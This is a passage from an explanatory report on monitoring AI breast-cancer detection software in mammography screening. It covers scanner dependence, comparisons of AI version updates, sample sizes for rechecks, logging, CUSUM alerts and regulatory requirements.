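A penalty on scanner information can conflict with accurate detection. In the earlier example, 0.5% of women imaged on scanner A and 2% of those imaged on scanner B had cancer. A perfect detector would flag exactly the women with cancer, so its output would be correlated with the scanner even though it used only lesions. Training that forces the features to be independent of the scanner would penalise this detector.

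Balancing cancers across scanners beforehand removes the conflict. This may explain why the distance correlation penalty helped little by itself on the chest X-rays but much more with balanced data.

Balancing doesn't solve the problem if the scanner and the lesion affect the same feature. Sharpness helps a model recognise both the scanner and a spiculated margin, so a network that discards sharpness may give spiculated and smooth masses similar scores. Its scanner effect and form effect would then both be close to zero, and an auditor who measured only the scanner effect would wrongly consider the correction a success.

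A probe that can no longer identify the scanner is therefore not enough to show that the correction worked. *ORBIT-AMD* (2026), a study of retinal disease, reports that training made images from two patient groups much harder to tell apart. It cautions that the groups also differed in age and disease, so the training may have removed more than traces of the camera.

After any retraining, the auditor should repeat the crossed test with editing programs the developer did not use in training, and compare the scanner, lesion and form effects with their values before the repair. Only the scanner effect should shrink.

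### When the AI version changes

Companies also update their detection models for reasons unrelated to scanners. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Version 1.7 was used in the MASAI trial, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024. The highest Transpara score is 10.

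| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The AUC for all cancers combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928. Version 2.1 gives high scores to more of the cancers that radiologists found, but also to more of the women they recalled unnecessarily. The number of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed. Part of the improvement may therefore be closer agreement with radiologists rather than better detection of the cancers they miss.

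The totals also don't show changes in individual cases. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose and 11 dropped. A programme should therefore list every cancer that crosses the threshold in either direction and have radiologists review the ones the new version would miss.

Larsen and colleagues did not check where the two versions placed their marks, so the higher scores may not all come from the lesions. All the images came from one Siemens model, so the comparison can't show whether the update changed the product's dependence on the scanner. This would be worth testing, because the company told the researchers that it had trained version 2.1 on more data from different makes of scanner.

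In Britain, an existing quality scheme for radiologists offers a faster check. The screening programme assesses its readers with the PERFORMS test sets, which are collections of difficult mammograms with known diagnoses. Taib, James and colleagues (2025) used these sets in *Keeping AI on Track*. According to *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, they ran two versions of the AI product Lunit Insight MMG on 600 cases. The older version had an AUC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, compared with 0.94 and 88.2% for the newer one. Neither AUC nor sensitivity differed significantly between versions.

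Because the diagnoses are already known, a programme could run such a test before installing an update. The test can also check whether the model marks the cancer in the right place. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) compared a product's marks with the positions of the cancers as well as scoring whole breasts. This exposes cases where the product gives a high score to the breast with cancer but marks the wrong place. However, a fixed test set can't reveal the effect of a new scanner or new processing software, because its images come from the old ones.

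### How many examinations a recheck needs

To compare a share *p*₁ before a change with a share *p*₂ after it, each period needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examinations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Detecting a rise in the recall rate from 3% to 9% requires 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0819) / 0.06², or about 240 examinations before the change and 240 after it. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 82% to 72% requires 7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.2016) / 0.10², or about 275 examinations of women with cancer in each period. If 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, finding 275 of them takes about 34,000 examinations.

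| Change to detect | Examinations in each period | Time at 250 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate from 10% to 30%, as for Mia in Scotland | 60 | 2 days |
| Recall rate from 3% to 9% | 240 | 1 week |
| Recall rate from 3% to 4% | 5,300 | 5 months |
| Recall rate from 3% to 3.5% | 19,700 | 1.5 years |
| Average score of healthy women up by 0.1 in log-odds | 3,500 | 3 months |
| Sensitivity from 82% to 72% | 34,000 | 2.6 years |

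An auditor can detect a rise of 0.1 in log-odds with 3,500 examinations from the scores themselves, but needs 19,700 to detect the resulting rise in recalls from 3% to about 3.5%, since a recall decision records only whether the score exceeded the threshold. (The figure for scores assumes a standard deviation of 1.5.)

Measuring sensitivity takes even longer than the table suggests, because interval cancers may not appear for two or three years. Some scanner software versions are in use for only a year or two, so a single site may never collect enough cancers to measure sensitivity on one version. Sites with the same scanner model and software would have to pool their results.

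Comparing two AI versions takes far fewer cancers when both score the same stored images. Detecting a difference as large as the one Larsen and colleagues found for cancers detected at screening would take about 180 cancers if both versions scored each one, compared with about 330 for each version if they scored different women.

The same approach could work for processing software if clinics kept the raw images. The manufacturer could process images of past cancers with both the old and new software, and the model could score both versions. The clinic would then know how the upgrade affects sensitivity before installing it. Keeping raw images from a few hundred women with cancer would be a small burden compared with waiting years for new cases.

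### What to log and when to check

For each examination, the programme should log the date, which machine was used, its software and processing versions, the dose setting, the AI version and the threshold. It should also keep the unrounded score of each image, the model's marks, the radiologists' decisions, the woman's age and breast density, whether it was her first screening, and the outcome once it is known. Without the software version, nobody could have linked the jumps in Mia's recall rate to the Scottish upgrade.

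How the programme summarises its scores also matters. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, all employees of the company Therapixel, monitored 36,581 results from four American centres. They correlated each centre's distribution of scores from 1 to 10 with a reference distribution. The correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, which they took to mean that the product was behaving as expected.

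A correlation can stay high even when the shares of the top scores change a lot. Suppose the reference shares for scores 1 to 10 are 30%, 20%, 14%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 3%, 2% and 2%. If the share with a score of 10 triples to 6% and the share with a score of 1 falls to 26%, the correlation is still 0.986. That is higher than the lowest of the four centres' values, so an alert based on correlation would probably miss a tripled recall rate.

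Adding up the excess recalls is more sensitive. Kundu and colleagues used a method of this kind, CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, to detect drift in their models' performance. If a programme expects 3 recalls per 100 women, it might allow 1.5 more for chance. It would then add any excess over 4.5 to a running total and subtract any shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero. If recalls rise to 9 per 100, the total grows by 4.5 with every 100 women and passes an alarm limit of 10 after 300. The programme should keep a separate total for each machine, because the Scottish upgrades happened on different dates.

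A recheck after an upgrade could then follow this order:

1. **Before the change.** Run a new AI version on stored examinations with known outcomes, and repeat the crossed test. For new processing software, compare both versions on the same raw images if possible.
2. **In the first week.** Have two radiologists read every examination without relying on the model's score, and compare each machine's scores with those from before the change.
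3. **If the scores have shifted.** Check whether the women have changed before adjusting anything. Set the new threshold on one group of examinations and confirm it on the next.
4. **In the following months.** Look for smaller shifts in the scores of healthy women, separately for dense and less dense breasts.
5. **As outcomes arrive.** Calculate sensitivity, including interval cancers, from pooled results for each combination of scanner software and AI version.

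The scanner part of the crossed test needs to be repeated for a new machine as soon as there are enough images to train a conversion program. Until then, the first week's scores are the best available warning.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official rules deal mainly with changes to the AI product. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes two developments from that year. The EU AI Act came into force in August. In December, the US FDA published its final recommendations for predetermined change control plans, which companies can use to have future updates approved in advance. To update a model without a new approval, a manufacturer must describe how it will collect data and retrain the model, and must monitor quality in real use.

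AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* reports that Article 4 of the Act also requires organisations that use AI, including hospitals, to make sure their staff understand it well enough. It describes an opinion paper in which the Spanish doctor Clemente García-Hidalgo argues that departments also need the practical ability to notice when a system performs poorly on their own patients.

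In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises departments to put one person in charge of monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director and support from medical physicists where appropriate. This is professional guidance, not law. Medical physicists would be particularly useful for scanner problems because they already collect the header data that Mackenzie and colleagues used in their audit.

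The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* finds that the FDA and European bodies emphasise monitoring but offer little or no guidance on which methods to use. Each programme therefore has to decide how large a shift matters and how many examinations to check.

Oversight of scanner upgrades also has a gap. A change control plan covers the AI company's changes to its own product, but not upgrades made by the scanner's manufacturer. Equipment checks cover the scanner, but not the AI scores. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions the US Mammography Quality Standards Act as a possible model for overseeing AI. The Act provides for continuing review of equipment, staff and image quality. Image quality alone would be a poor test, because both commercial systems in Verboom's study lost accuracy on images that radiologists considered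 acceptable.

Automatic alignment changes the output of an approved medical device. Roschewitz and colleagues accept that a company would have to agree on such changes with regulators in advance, and that regular audits against human readers would still be necessary.

These publications describe duties concerning data, retraining, performance, staff and monitoring, but none of those duties requires evidence that a model's score depends on lesion morphology rather than the scanner. A screening programme that wants this evidence can require, as a condition of purchase, the written dependence claim, the share of cancers from each scanner in the training data, permission to submit edited images, and notice before every update.
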